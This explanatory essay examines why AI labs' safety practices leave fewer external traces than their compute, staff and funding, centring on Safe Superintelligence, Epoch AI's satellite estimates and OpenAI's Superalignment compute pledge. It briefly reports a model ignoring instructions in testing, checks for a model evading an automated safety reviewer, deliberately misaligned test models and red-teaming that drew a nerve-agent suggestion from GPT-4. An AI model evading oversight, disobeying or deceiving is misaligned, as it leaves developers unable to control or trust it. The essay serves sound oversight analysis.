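# Why an AI lab's safety practices leave fewer external traces than its capabilities

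## What is an external trace of an AI lab?

An AI lab is an organisation that develops artificial intelligence models. An external trace of a lab is evidence about it that a person with no inside access can find. Governments, investors, journalists and rival labs depend on these traces to judge a lab from outside, because most of its work happens in private. Examples include power permits for data centres, funding announcements, job advertisements and research papers. Internal test results become external traces only if they leave the company.

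Some of a lab's activities leave more of these traces than others. A lab that buys chips, hires researchers or raises money deals with suppliers, employees and investors, any of whom may leave evidence of their own. A lab that tests a model for dangerous behaviour, or decides against training one, may deal with nobody outside the lab. Competitors lack this information too. OpenAI wrote in its late 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future* that it makes consequential safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". OpenAI was arguing for shared standards and so had a reason to stress the point, but few outsiders should be better placed than a direct competitor to know what other labs do.

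### Independent and self-reported traces

An independent trace is one that someone other than the lab produces or holds. For example, the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital lists Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a secretive AI lab, on its website as a company it has backed since 2024. A self-reported trace is one that the lab writes, such as a policy or a blog post. Self-reports can be accurate and detailed, and a lab that publishes one runs some risk that a former employee or a regulator will contradict it. But the lab chooses what to publish, when to publish it and how to word it, and readers can't know what it left out.

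Many documents contain both kinds of evidence, so an outsider does better to sort individual claims than whole documents. In a joint press release with SSI, *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (July 2026), the chip maker Nvidia confirmed that it had invested in SSI and that its hardware would let the lab expand its computing power about tenfold. These claims are independent traces because Nvidia knows what it sells and what it has paid for. The release also credits SSI with two years of work towards a "robustly aligned" AI, roughly one that dependably pursues what its developers intend. Nvidia had access to SSI's research before it invested, but the release contains no method, test or result showing what Nvidia learned about alignment, so on that subject it is little better evidence than a post on SSI's own website.

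Nvidia owns shares in SSI and supplies it, and Sequoia gains if SSI's value rises, so neither is neutral. Evidence from them is independent only in the sense that the lab does not control it.

Some traces come from people inside a lab who speak without its authority. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal used accounts from unnamed people to describe SSI's working habits, and JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b* summarised its report. SSI did not write those accounts, but readers cannot check them. Employees can also speak under their own names. In 2026 more than 1,300 people at AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help them pace AI progress, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI lab Anthropic, counts SSI among the labs with senior signatories. The statement is evidence of what individuals at SSI think about the speed of the industry,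 but it does not show how SSI tests or guards its models.

### Capability inputs and safety practices

A lab builds AI systems from compute, talent and capital, which are its capability inputs. Compute is processing power, such as the Nvidia computers SSI expects to receive. Talent is skilled staff, such as SSI's chief executive Ilya Sutskever, who contributed to AlexNet and to OpenAI's GPT models. Capital is money, such as the $1 billion SSI raised within months of its founding. None of these is a capability, because a lab can spend heavily on an approach that fails. The venture capital firm Radical Ventures makes this point when it attributes SSI's $32 billion valuation to the team, the goal and the amount of money investors were willing to put behind them, rather than to anything SSI had demonstrated.

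Safety practices consist of alignment work, internal red-teaming, security discipline and the procedures by which a lab decides whether to train, use or release a model. Alignment work is research and training that aims to make an AI system pursue what its developers intend. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, gives the example of Conjecture, a startup that has investigated an architecture called Cognitive Emulation, which aims to limit a system's capabilities and make it reason in ways people can understand and control.

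In red-teaming, testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm so that developers can fix the faults. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-range model it released in September 2026. It put the model through difficult evaluations with broken search tools and explicit restrictions, and looked for attempts to get around an automated safety reviewer. OpenAI observed no such attempts, according to its statement in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*.

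Security discipline protects a lab's secrets from thieves and careless insiders. The most valuable secrets are often the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. As a modest example of this discipline, SSI reportedly has job candidates leave their phones in a signal-blocking cage before they enter the office.

The decision procedures can be formal rules or the habits of a few executives. One decision became public in September 2026, when OpenAI abandoned plans for a more advanced model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In testing, Astra had often ignored instructions and behaved unpredictably, according to an AFP report in Hindustan Times. The cancellation alone doesn't show outsiders what threshold Astra missed, who had the authority to stop it, or how many earlier models came close to the same result but went ahead.

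### The likelihood ratio

How far a trace should change an outsider's opinion depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For example, a diner might wonder whether a restaurant's kitchen is clean. If 95 in 100 clean restaurants display a sign praising their own hygiene, and 90 in 100 dirty ones do too, the ratio is 95/90, or about 1.06. A diner who began with even odds should then put the chance of a clean kitchen at about 51%. If 90 in 100 clean restaurants pass an unannounced inspection, but only 10 in 100 dirty ones do, a pass has a ratio of 9 and should move the diner from even odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. Evidence with a ratio near 1 should barely change the diner's opinion, however prominently the restaurant displays it, and evidence with a ratio well below 1 counts against the claim.

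Nobody has frequencies like these for AI labs, because measuring them would require a list of labs already known to be careful or careless. The ratio is therefore a matter of judgement, but it still helps to consider how likely each kind of lab would be to leave a given trace. A general promise to put safety first takes little effort, so a careless lab would make it about as readily as a careful one. A self-report can be stronger evidence when it involves a sacrifice or embarrasses the lab. OpenAI writes that in September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, and that this put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If the pause set OpenAI back as much as it describes, a lab indifferent to safety would have been less likely to undertake it. But such a lab might also have been more likely to need a pause, so the ratio is hard to estimate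 even in this case.

### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left as chief scientist of OpenAI in May 2024 and a month later founded SSI with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple. They announced the company on what Fortune (2024) called a "bare-bones website". The company is named after its aim, which is to build a superintelligence (an AI system that outperforms people across nearly all fields) and make it safe.

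The website has hardly grown since. In August 2026 SSI's front page had about 220 words, plus links for job applications, updates and contact. The founders' central commitment is to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". They do not explain how SSI measures whether safety is ahead, or what the company would do if it fell behind. They also say that SSI's business model insulates safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressure, but give no details. SSI's *Updates* (2025) page had two entries by December 2025. In September 2024 the company announced that it had raised $1 billion. In July 2025 Sutskever told staff and investors that Gross had left, that he himself was now chief executive, and that "we have the compute, we have the team, and we know what to do". Both entries concern capability inputs, and neither describes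 a safety practice.

Outside reports give a fuller account of SSI's size. The company had about 20 employees in 2025, according to JNS, and more than 50 by August 2026, according to the Israeli business newspaper Globes. Globes put its total funding at $7 billion in August 2026, while Singh, writing in October, cited The Economist's figure of $8 billion. Press and company accounts describe three rounds that add up to the higher figure: $1 billion in 2024, about $2 billion in 2025 and about $5 billion from Nvidia in 2026. The lower figure would fit the last two rounds alone, although Globes gives no breakdown.

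SSI is a product-free lab, meaning one that develops AI models but has released none to the public. Fortune (2025) noted in February 2025 that it had no product ready for market, and Dina (2026), in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, still called it "a lab with no product" in July 2026. In early August, Gavin Baker, the founder of the investment firm Atreides Management and an investor in SSI, said on a podcast that SSI planned to release its first model that month. Later in August, Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has also invested in SSI, posted that he had gained access to a new model, which he did not name, and that it would be the most important release of the year. The commentator Andrew Curran then passed on rumours, which he described as unverified, of a breakthrough in continual learning at a lab outside the leading group. The Chinese technology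 outlet 机器之心 (2026) concluded in *Ilya新模型要来了？* that these reports together pointed to SSI.

Continual learning means that a model keeps learning after its initial training. Unnamed experts told Globes that SSI's model could update its own weights while reading a document, and some of them expected this to make the model safer too. Uri Eliabayev, an AI consultant, saw no guarantee or proof of greater security, and warned that constant learning might change the model's nature in unexpected ways. Neither side cited any test by SSI. The rumours were fairly specific about what the model could do, but both sides had to infer its safety from that description.

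The release does not appear to have happened. FutureSearch's *What form will Safe Superintelligence Inc.'s (SSI) FIRST public release take* (2026), a forecast from November, states that the August rumours "failed to materialize" and that SSI had published neither papers nor models. FutureSearch is a forecasting company, and its text reads as if software had written it, so it is weak evidence on its own. But Singh also described SSI's funding and aims on 22 October without mentioning any model, and a first release from a company watched so closely by investors and reporters would probably have made news. SSI is therefore still "product-free", even if it has let a few chosen testers use a model in private, and there are no release documents to check for safety information.

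SSI's release plans are less clear than its record. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025, according to JNS, that SSI would release nothing until it had built superintelligence. Late that year, according to FutureSearch, Sutskever acknowledged that even a direct route to superintelligence would involve gradual release. FutureSearch gives a 38% chance that SSI will still have released nothing by the end of 2028, a 29% chance that its first release will be a research publication or public demonstration, and a 24% chance that it will be a limited hosted model or developer access. These are one company's estimates, and it has almost no data on SSI.

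A lab with no products may still have powerful models and use them inside the company, which is called internal deployment. But outsiders cannot test a model that isn't public, which makes it harder to judge both its capability and its safety. In a separate forecast of when new labs will reach the frontier, FutureSearch found that any question settled by products or leaderboards cannot be used for SSI. For labs that release nothing, it had to rely on press reporting and independent expert assessment.

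### Other new labs

SSI is the best-known "neolab", the word investors and journalists use for a young company, usually led by prominent researchers, that pursues long-term technical breakthroughs ahead of revenue. Singh reports that The Economist counted 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion in total. Fewer than 35% of them, so at most ten, had a commercial offering, and only slightly more than half had published any code, often as research demonstrations. If the $23 billion includes all of SSI's $8 billion, SSI accounts for about a third of the money.

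The totals depend on which labs one counts. Radical Ventures, which invests in AI companies and has an interest in the category, puts them at more than 40 neolabs and $40 billion over three years. The Economist's figures do not give an exact number of labs in SSI's position, because a lab with no commercial offering may still have given a model away. Some neolabs have released products. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by the former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, raised $2 billion and has launched Tinker, a platform on which researchers and developers can customise AI models. Its customers can at least examine what the platform does, whereas nobody outside SSI is publicly known to have had the chance to examine an SSI model.

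## Why do compute, talent and capital become visible?

A lab has to get its compute, talent and capital from other people, and it can't fully control what they do with what they learn. Some of the evidence, such as building permits, becomes public by law. The rest comes out because a supplier wants publicity, an investor talks to a reporter, or a company has to inform its own shareholders.

### Compute

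AI chips turn the electricity they use into heat, so a large data centre needs bulky cooling equipment, such as chillers, to protect billions of dollars of hardware, and this equipment is hard to hide. The research institute Epoch AI, in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, gives this as a key reason why outsiders can find such sites.

Several parties outside the lab hold evidence about its compute. Chip sellers know what they ship and to whom, although their public accounts mostly give totals. NVIDIA (2026), in its quarterly report for the period to 26 July, disclosed that five unnamed direct customers accounted for 70% of the money customers owed it. Cloud providers know who rents their machines, and utilities know how much power a site receives. The first data centre that Elon Musk's AI company xAI built in Memphis was receiving 150 megawatts (MW) from the grid, and xAI had requested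 another 150, according to a May 2025 document from the city's utility cited by Cleanview, which tracks data-centre projects.

Permit offices hold some of the most detailed records on data centres. In the United States, a data centre normally needs an air quality permit for its backup diesel generators. The application gives the number of generators and the power of each, and often includes blueprints, the address and the owner's name. Many local governments put these documents online.

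Anyone with a modest budget can also buy satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that Epoch AI publishes its estimates, while the research firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar model to companies for forecasting and business intelligence. Because businesses will pay to know how much compute their rivals and customers have, outsiders don't need to rely on a single source.

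### From a satellite image to a chip count

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the institute estimates a data centre's size. Epoch first finds the site through news reports, company announcements, social media or satellite images. It then looks for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse.

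The next step is to count the cooling units. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that visible features, such as the number and diameter of the fans, predict how much heat a unit can remove. From this it estimates the site's IT power, which is the electrical capacity available to the computing hardware:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

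The overhead is there because lighting and power supplies also produce heat, so the cooling system has to remove somewhat more heat than the computers produce.

This step can be checked against a permit. At one building of a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and used its model to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit document listed the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, 3 gallons per minute correspond to one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 watts of heat, so the permit implies about 211.7 MW, which is within 1% of Epoch AI's estimate.

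The last step converts megawatts into a number of chips. Each chip also needs power for its share of the processors, memory and networking around it, which brings the total for Nvidia's recent servers to about 1.74 times the chip's rated power. A hypothetical chip rated at 1,000 watts would need 1,740 watts of IT power, and a 100 MW site could run about 57,000 of them. If Epoch AI doesn't know which chips a site contains, it infers them from what the owner was acquiring at the time. It then converts the total into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match the site's theoretical peak speed.

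Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) second and much larger data centre in Memphis, shows how these methods work together. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), land clearing began in February 2025. By September, satellite images showed 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to support about 200 MW. SpaceX then published more exact numbers in its S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. The S-1 described a first cluster of about 110,000 chips using about 210 MW, which was consistent with the estimate from the images.

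The filing also gave numbers for two later expansions. Epoch AI interpreted them as covering only the AI servers, and its method adds 14% for other computing equipment. The table shows how Epoch AI used the figures to reach its estimate of 946 MW, which it published in the summer of 2026 and still used in November.

| Date | Chips | AI server power | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
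| October 2025 | 110,000 | 210 MW | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| April 2026 | 220,000 | 430 MW | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 2026 | 440,000 | 830 MW | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |

The 946 MW figure therefore comes mainly from a self-reported trace, although a company that misleads investors in an S-1 risks legal action. Satellite images provide an independent check. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* records that in June 2026 the visible cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the gas turbines about 900 MW, which are 10% and 5% below 946 MW. These estimates are close enough to make the filing credible, but they test the power figure better than the chip count, because the images don't show whether the racks inside are full.

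Outsiders have also used images to dispute a claim about this site. Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 gigawatt (1,000 MW), but according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, an Epoch AI satellite image suggested that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling at the time.

### How accurate are the estimates?

Estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For Colossus 2, that would mean a range of roughly 680 to 1,320 MW. The uncertainty there is probably smaller, because Epoch AI trusts estimates based on known chips more than those based on cooling.

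Large errors occur. When the institute first analysed Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external fans, so the cooling model doesn't cover them.

An estimate of a data center's compute based on its power can be wrong even when the power estimate is sound. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* (2026) records a November 2026 correction to the estimates for a Huawei site in Wuhu, China. The power estimate barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW, but the compute estimate fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents because Epoch AI had revised its view of which chips the site contained.

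Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only 45% of the world's AI compute, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. A competitor, journalist or government with no access to Colossus 2 can still learn its approximate size, when it grew and what it probably cost.

### Talent

Researchers have careers before and after they work at any one lab. Former employers know when they left, co-authors know what they used to work on, and many researchers list their jobs on sites such as LinkedIn. Even if a lab asks staff to leave its name off their profiles, a rival that hires one of them can still announce the hire.

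After Daniel Gross left SSI, for example, SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that he had joined Meta's Superintelligence Labs. Reporters have also found out roughly how many people SSI employs, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* places them in offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv.

A researcher's earlier publications are stronger evidence of skill than of current work, since many researchers change direction when they change jobs, and a move to a secretive lab may be the last public sign of their work for years. The same sources can show when safety staff join or leave a lab, but it is harder to tell what those moves mean for its safety practices.

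### Capital

Investors have their own reasons to disclose their investments. A venture capital firm raises money from backers who want to see its record, and a stake in a famous lab is good advertising. This is presumably why Sequoia Capital displays SSI on its website even though SSI publishes so little. Data companies such as PitchBook then collect these disclosures. SiliconANGLE took its figures for SSI's funding and valuation from PitchBook.

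Each new investor is also another possible source for reporters. Globes names Alphabet, the investor Yuri Milner and the Israeli firms OurCrowd and VentureIsrael among SSI's backers. It also reports estimates that some of its investors are pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a product. The newspaper does not say who made the estimates, so they are much weaker evidence than an investor's own list of holdings.

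A company that wants to sell shares to the public has to disclose far more than a private one. SpaceX's S-1 gave outsiders the chip counts for Colossus 2. Anthropic has also filed an S-1, and *AI #193*, by thezvi, quotes a warning to investors in the amended version that the company may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Labs that stay private, like SSI, don't have to file an S-1, so outsiders depend more on investors and the press. This is one reason why published totals for SSI's funding differ by a billion dollars.

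### Nvidia's deal with SSI

SSI's partnership with Nvidia is a trace of both compute and capital. In a joint release on 27 July 2026, the companies confirmed that Nvidia had made a "substantial investment" in SSI and that SSI would get access to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest computing platform. They also said they would work together on Nvidia's current and future hardware.

The release doesn't say how much Nvidia is investing. The $5 billion figure comes from one person briefed on the deal, according to CNA's *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says*, a Reuters report that credits Bloomberg with publishing the amount earlier. Two people told Reuters that the companies had agreed the deal within weeks. The press reports make this amount plausible, but they may share a source, and neither company has confirmed it publicly. Nvidia's report for the quarter that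 ended the day before the announcement doesn't confirm the amount either, because it lists $25 billion in commitments to buy shares in AI model makers, infrastructure financiers and other private companies as a single total, without naming the companies.

The release gives no starting point for the promised tenfold increase in compute ("an order of magnitude"). If SSI had the equivalent of 1,000 H100 chips before the deal, it would end up with 10,000, less than 1% of Colossus 2. If it had 10,000, it would end up with 100,000, or about 9%. The release also doesn't specify whether SSI will own or rent the machines, where they will be, or how the companies are measuring compute. Newer chips are faster, so a lab could get ten times the computing speed with far fewer than ten times the chips.

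The joint release also gives no deadline for the tenfold increase, though it-daily's *Nvidia Pours Billions Into Safe Superintelligence* reports that SSI plans to reach it within twelve months. In the release's legal notice, the companies class their expectations for the partnership as forward-looking statements, which may not come true. Outsiders therefore have good evidence that SSI has secured a supplier for a large expansion, but none yet that the machines are running.

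Nvidia is both an investor in SSI and a seller of processors, which makes the money harder to interpret. According to Globes, SSI will probably in effect repay the investment by buying Nvidia's processors. If so, an outsider who counted both $5 billion of new capital and $5 billion of new hardware would be counting the same resource twice.

This is still a lot to know about a lab that has published almost nothing. Nvidia is a listed company whose shareholders want to hear about its customers, and people who knew the price talked to reporters even though the companies had kept it private.

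### What the inputs leave hidden

The methods that work for Colossus 2 work much less well for a small lab. Epoch AI generally tracks sites that will reach about 100 MW of IT power when complete, and such a site costs about $3.8 billion under its cost model, including land, buildings and hardware. SSI had raised only about $3 billion before Nvidia's investment. It could not have paid for a single data centre of that size, so outsiders would have learned almost nothing from its absence from a list of large sites.

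Small labs usually rent compute, so their use is hidden in a cloud provider's total. Even large customers' arrangements are often secret. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, without giving each one's share. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative", although the owner is certain. A satellite can show that a building has cooling for 200 MW, but not whose software is running inside.

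Capacity is also different from use. The sites Epoch AI covers typically use 60% to 80% of their power capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. A lab may use much of that power to serve customers or run experiments that fail, and few companies now publish how much compute they used to train a particular model. Power is a poor guide even to computing speed when sites use different chips. In November 2026, an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had 1,037 MW of IT power, more than Colossus 2, but about a quarter less compute.

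The largest gap is in research ideas, which leave no physical trace. A better training method can get more capability from the same chips, and it may exist only in a few people's heads and a private code repository. SSI's investors are betting on such a method. Sutskever explained the Nvidia deal by saying that SSI had research "worthy of scaling up", but outsiders can't tell from the size of the order whether he is right. Globes argues that if the rumours about SSI's continual-learning model were true, models would become more efficient and the advantage of scale would shrink. Estimates based on chips would then understate what SSI could do.

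### Are capabilities as hidden as safety?

Chips, staff and money don't show what a model can do, so one could object that a lab's capabilities are just as hidden as its safety practices. This objection has some force for a lab without a product. SSI has raised $8 billion, but nobody outside the company can name a task its models perform well.

But the inputs set rough bounds on what a lab can train. Training a model takes a certain number of operations, and a lab's chips limit how many it can perform in a given time. Suppose a company used all of Colossus 2 for a 90-day training run. A lab with 10,000 H100-equivalents, running at the same efficiency, would need about 27 years to do the same computation. With 100,000, it would need nearly three years. An outsider who knew only roughly how many chips the smaller lab had could rule out a run of that size there in the near future.

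When nobody knows a lab's chip count, the money it has raised gives a similar bound on its compute. Epoch AI puts the cost of a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking. If SSI put all of the $8 billion it has reportedly raised into a data centre, it could own about 210 MW, or about 310 MW if someone else provided the building. That is between a fifth and a third of Colossus 2. The bound is loose, because SSI could rent a larger system for a shorter time or get generous terms from Nvidia, but it is enough to distinguish SSI from a lab that could afford several sites like Colossus 2.

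A bound on training compute is only an indirect bound on capability. Epoch AI writes that larger single sites make it easier to train more capable models, but this is only a tendency. A lab with better ideas could outperform one with more chips, and a lab that builds on another company's freely available model benefits from compute it never bought. The bound is also mainly an upper bound, since a lab with a huge data centre may still produce a poor model. Estimates of capability from inputs can therefore be badly wrong, but they rest on something measurable, and evidence about chips or money can improve them.

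Safety practices have no comparable measure. A lab that spends a third of its compute on alignment work can have the same chips, permits and cooling towers as a lab that spends none. If both kinds of lab are equally likely to produce a satellite image, the image is no evidence of which kind it shows. The number of safety staff comes closest to a visible input, but it is a weak guide at a lab like SSI, where the same researchers may work on both safety and capability. A small computing budget may limit the damage a careless lab can do by limiting its capabilities, but it doesn't indicate how careful the lab is.

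## Why do safety practices leave so few traces?

Most safety work uses compute and staff that a lab is already paying for, and researchers report their findings to colleagues. Outsiders take part in some of this work, and those cases help distinguish what a lab has to keep private from what it prefers to keep private.

### What each practice leaves behind

Alignment researchers train a model towards the behaviour they want, then look for signs that the training has failed. In 2023, OpenAI planned for one such team to automate searches for bad behaviour and for suspicious patterns inside the model, and to deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its methods would catch them. This kind of work produces code, training data, experiment logs and internal reports. Outsiders see some of it if the lab publishes a paper or works with university researchers, and they can observe a model's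 behaviour once it is public. Labs keep the rest private for commercial reasons, since a method that makes a model do what its developers intend also tends to make it a better product. They also keep failed experiments private, because few companies want to publicise their failures.

Red-teaming brings in outsiders more often. OpenAI hired 50 academics and experts to attack GPT-4 over six months, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). One of them, the chemical engineer Andrew White, used the model to suggest a new nerve agent. The most useful record of such a test is a collection of successful attacks, which a lab has good reason to guard. White's transcripts, for example, could help a poisoner. The public usually gets only a summary. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that public information rarely gives the precise conditions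 of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

Outsiders also can't easily tell how thorough the testing was, because using a model doesn't reveal whether its testers had days or months. Members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressure to rush their tests of GPT-4o to meet a May 2024 launch date, according to three unnamed people in a Washington Post story carried by the Sun Journal. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* cites a later Financial Times report that OpenAI was giving testers days, sometimes less than a week. Both stories depended on insiders who were willing to talk.

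Even a large testing effort uses too little computing power to stand out, so a lab's electricity bill would not reveal whether it had done the testing. OpenAI announced that it had spent weeks testing the safeguards of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, with "over 700,000 A100-equivalent GPU hours of automated testing" (quoted in India Gazette's *OpenAI names ex-Uber India head Prabhjeet Singh as India MD*). The A100 is an older Nvidia chip with about a third of the H100's peak speed. A data centre the size of Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, could in theory run all of this testing in about 12 minutes.

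Security work is largely routine. Staff limit who can copy the model weights, watch for unusual access and rehearse their response to a theft. This work produces access logs, incident reports and lists of weaknesses. Publishing the lists of weaknesses would mainly help thieves. Companies do share these records with some outsiders, such as the penetration testers they hire to break into their systems, but Brundage and colleagues note that they do so under carefully controlled terms.

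Decision procedures leave memos, minutes, votes and chat messages. Business partners and lawyers may see these, and a court can demand them. In May 2026 a court heard recorded testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), she said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had wrongly told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Musk owns a competing AI company and had his own reasons to sue, but the public might never have heard this without his lawsuit.

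Sometimes a lab creates no lasting record. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. An independent investigation into the allegations behind his dismissal produced no written report, according to Tech Brew. Sutskever, then a board member and now the head of SSI, had compiled about seventy pages of internal messages as evidence against Altman. According to thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, which draws on a New Yorker investigation published in April 2026, he sent this material as disappearing messages because he feared Altman.

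### Safety work shares staff and machines with everything else

A change in a lab's safety work may alter little of what outsiders can see. A hypothetical lab rents 100 MW of computing capacity and uses 20% of it for safety. Its managers could cut that share to 2% with an internal memo, but to double the lab's compute they would need a new contract, more power and perhaps new permits.

| Situation | Capacity and contract | Safety work | Other work |
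|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 MW, first contract | 20 MW | 80 MW |
| Safety share cut to 2% | 100 MW, same contract | 2 MW | 98 MW |
| Compute doubled, safety share still 20% | 200 MW, new contract | 40 MW | 160 MW |
| Compute doubled, safety share cut to 2% | 200 MW, new contract | 4 MW | 196 MW |

A lab that cuts safety work from 20 MW to 2 MW gains 22.5% more compute for everything else without buying any chips. Its landlord, chip supplier and utility wouldn't notice the change. They would notice if the lab doubled its total compute, but they couldn't tell whether it had kept its safety share or cut it, even though keeping it would mean ten times as much compute for safety.

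Compute is an imperfect measure of safety work. Reading a model's answers closely takes skilled people but little compute. Some training runs serve both safety and capabilities, and a lab could raise the share of compute it reports as safety work by relabelling them.

Safety work is easier to follow when a lab gives it a separate team and budget. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Outsiders could then ask about that figure, but only OpenAI had the records needed to check it.

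Outsiders first learned of a problem on 17 May 2024, when Leike announced his resignation and wrote on X that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Four days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI had never come close to that amount. Half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team's work told him that OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers request more in between, but that its leadership routinely rejected the team's requests. By then OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25 people, ten months after announcing its formation.

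A more exact figure appeared almost two years later, when The New Yorker spoke to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. They put its share at between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute. One researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. In the passages thezvi quotes, OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for work that made money. Leike also complained to Murati, who reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic.

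Two sets of interviews and Leike's public complaint make it very likely that the team received far less than 20%. Whether OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024 depends on what the 20% meant, and one of Kahn's sources said the company never told the team how to calculate it. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk of it in the fourth. Under the last reading, a team that had received 1% or 2% after ten months was still on schedule. That reading became hard to defend when OpenAI disbanded the team, although the company moved the remaining staff to other jobs there and could argue that some of their later work counted.

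The two percentages are also shares of different totals. The New Yorker's sources spoke of OpenAI's compute, while the pledge covered what the company had secured by July 2023. If its compute had tripled since then, 2% of the new total would have equalled 6% of the old one, which is still well short of 20%.

The pledge was weak evidence of OpenAI's intentions. Leike told The New Yorker that it was "a pretty effective retention tool", and a lab could make such a pledge to keep its researchers whether or not it meant to deliver. But it at least gave employees and reporters a commitment to hold OpenAI to. SSI promises to keep safety ahead of capabilities but has published no figure for the compute or staff it will devote to that.

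### Safety work often produces knowledge

A safety team may discover that a training method makes a model deceptive, or that a safeguard fails in Welsh, and the result fits in a short memo. The lab's decision not to use the method may leave even less evidence than the experiment.

Published research is an exception. In December 2023 the Superalignment team released a paper on experiments in which a less powerful model controlled a more powerful one. Other researchers could examine the method and argue about whether it would work for a superintelligence. Scorecards of AI companies often count such papers. But even an honest paper may leave readers unsure whether the lab has made its models safer or only more capable.

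*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) measured how closely scores on standard safety tests followed general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, across dozens of models. Many of the scores rose with both capability and training compute. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress in safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

Suppose a lab announces that its new model scores 80% on a test of truthfulness, up from 65% for its predecessor. If other labs' models of the same general ability average 79%, an outsider would expect 14 of the 15 points from the increase in general ability, which the lab might have achieved by buying more chips. The remaining point could reflect something this lab did differently, but it could easily be noise.

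A safety improvement that comes from greater capability still counts when judging whether a particular model is safe enough for a particular use. A model that knows more medicine may give patients less false advice, and the patients have no reason to care which team was responsible. The improvement is less useful for judging whether the lab takes safety seriously, because a careless lab would make the same gains by scaling up. It is also little reassurance about hazards that grow with capability, such as a model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

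Ren and colleagues propose reserving the term "AI safety research" for goals that tests can separate from general progress in capabilities. This would let outsiders compare labs more fairly, but they would need test results from many models at similar levels of capability, and they have none for a lab without products, such as SSI.

### Success is an accident that doesn't happen

A new model that solves a famous mathematical problem gives its developers a result to show. If good safety work prevents a disaster, outsiders see only that no disaster happened, which may also be true of a careless lab that has been lucky so far.

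An outsider can learn only slowly from a clean safety record. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a careful lab has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year and a careless one has a 5% chance. A year without an accident then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, in favour of the lab being careful. Ten such years would raise the ratio to about 1.5, which moves an outsider from even odds to 60%. SSI has existed for just over two years, so its ratio would be about 1.09. This assumes the public would hear of an accident inside the company.

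Companies can misread a record of few incidents as badly as outsiders do. On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a distillation tower. Flammable liquid escaped and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring more than 170. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined safety at BP's five US refineries and reported in January 2007.

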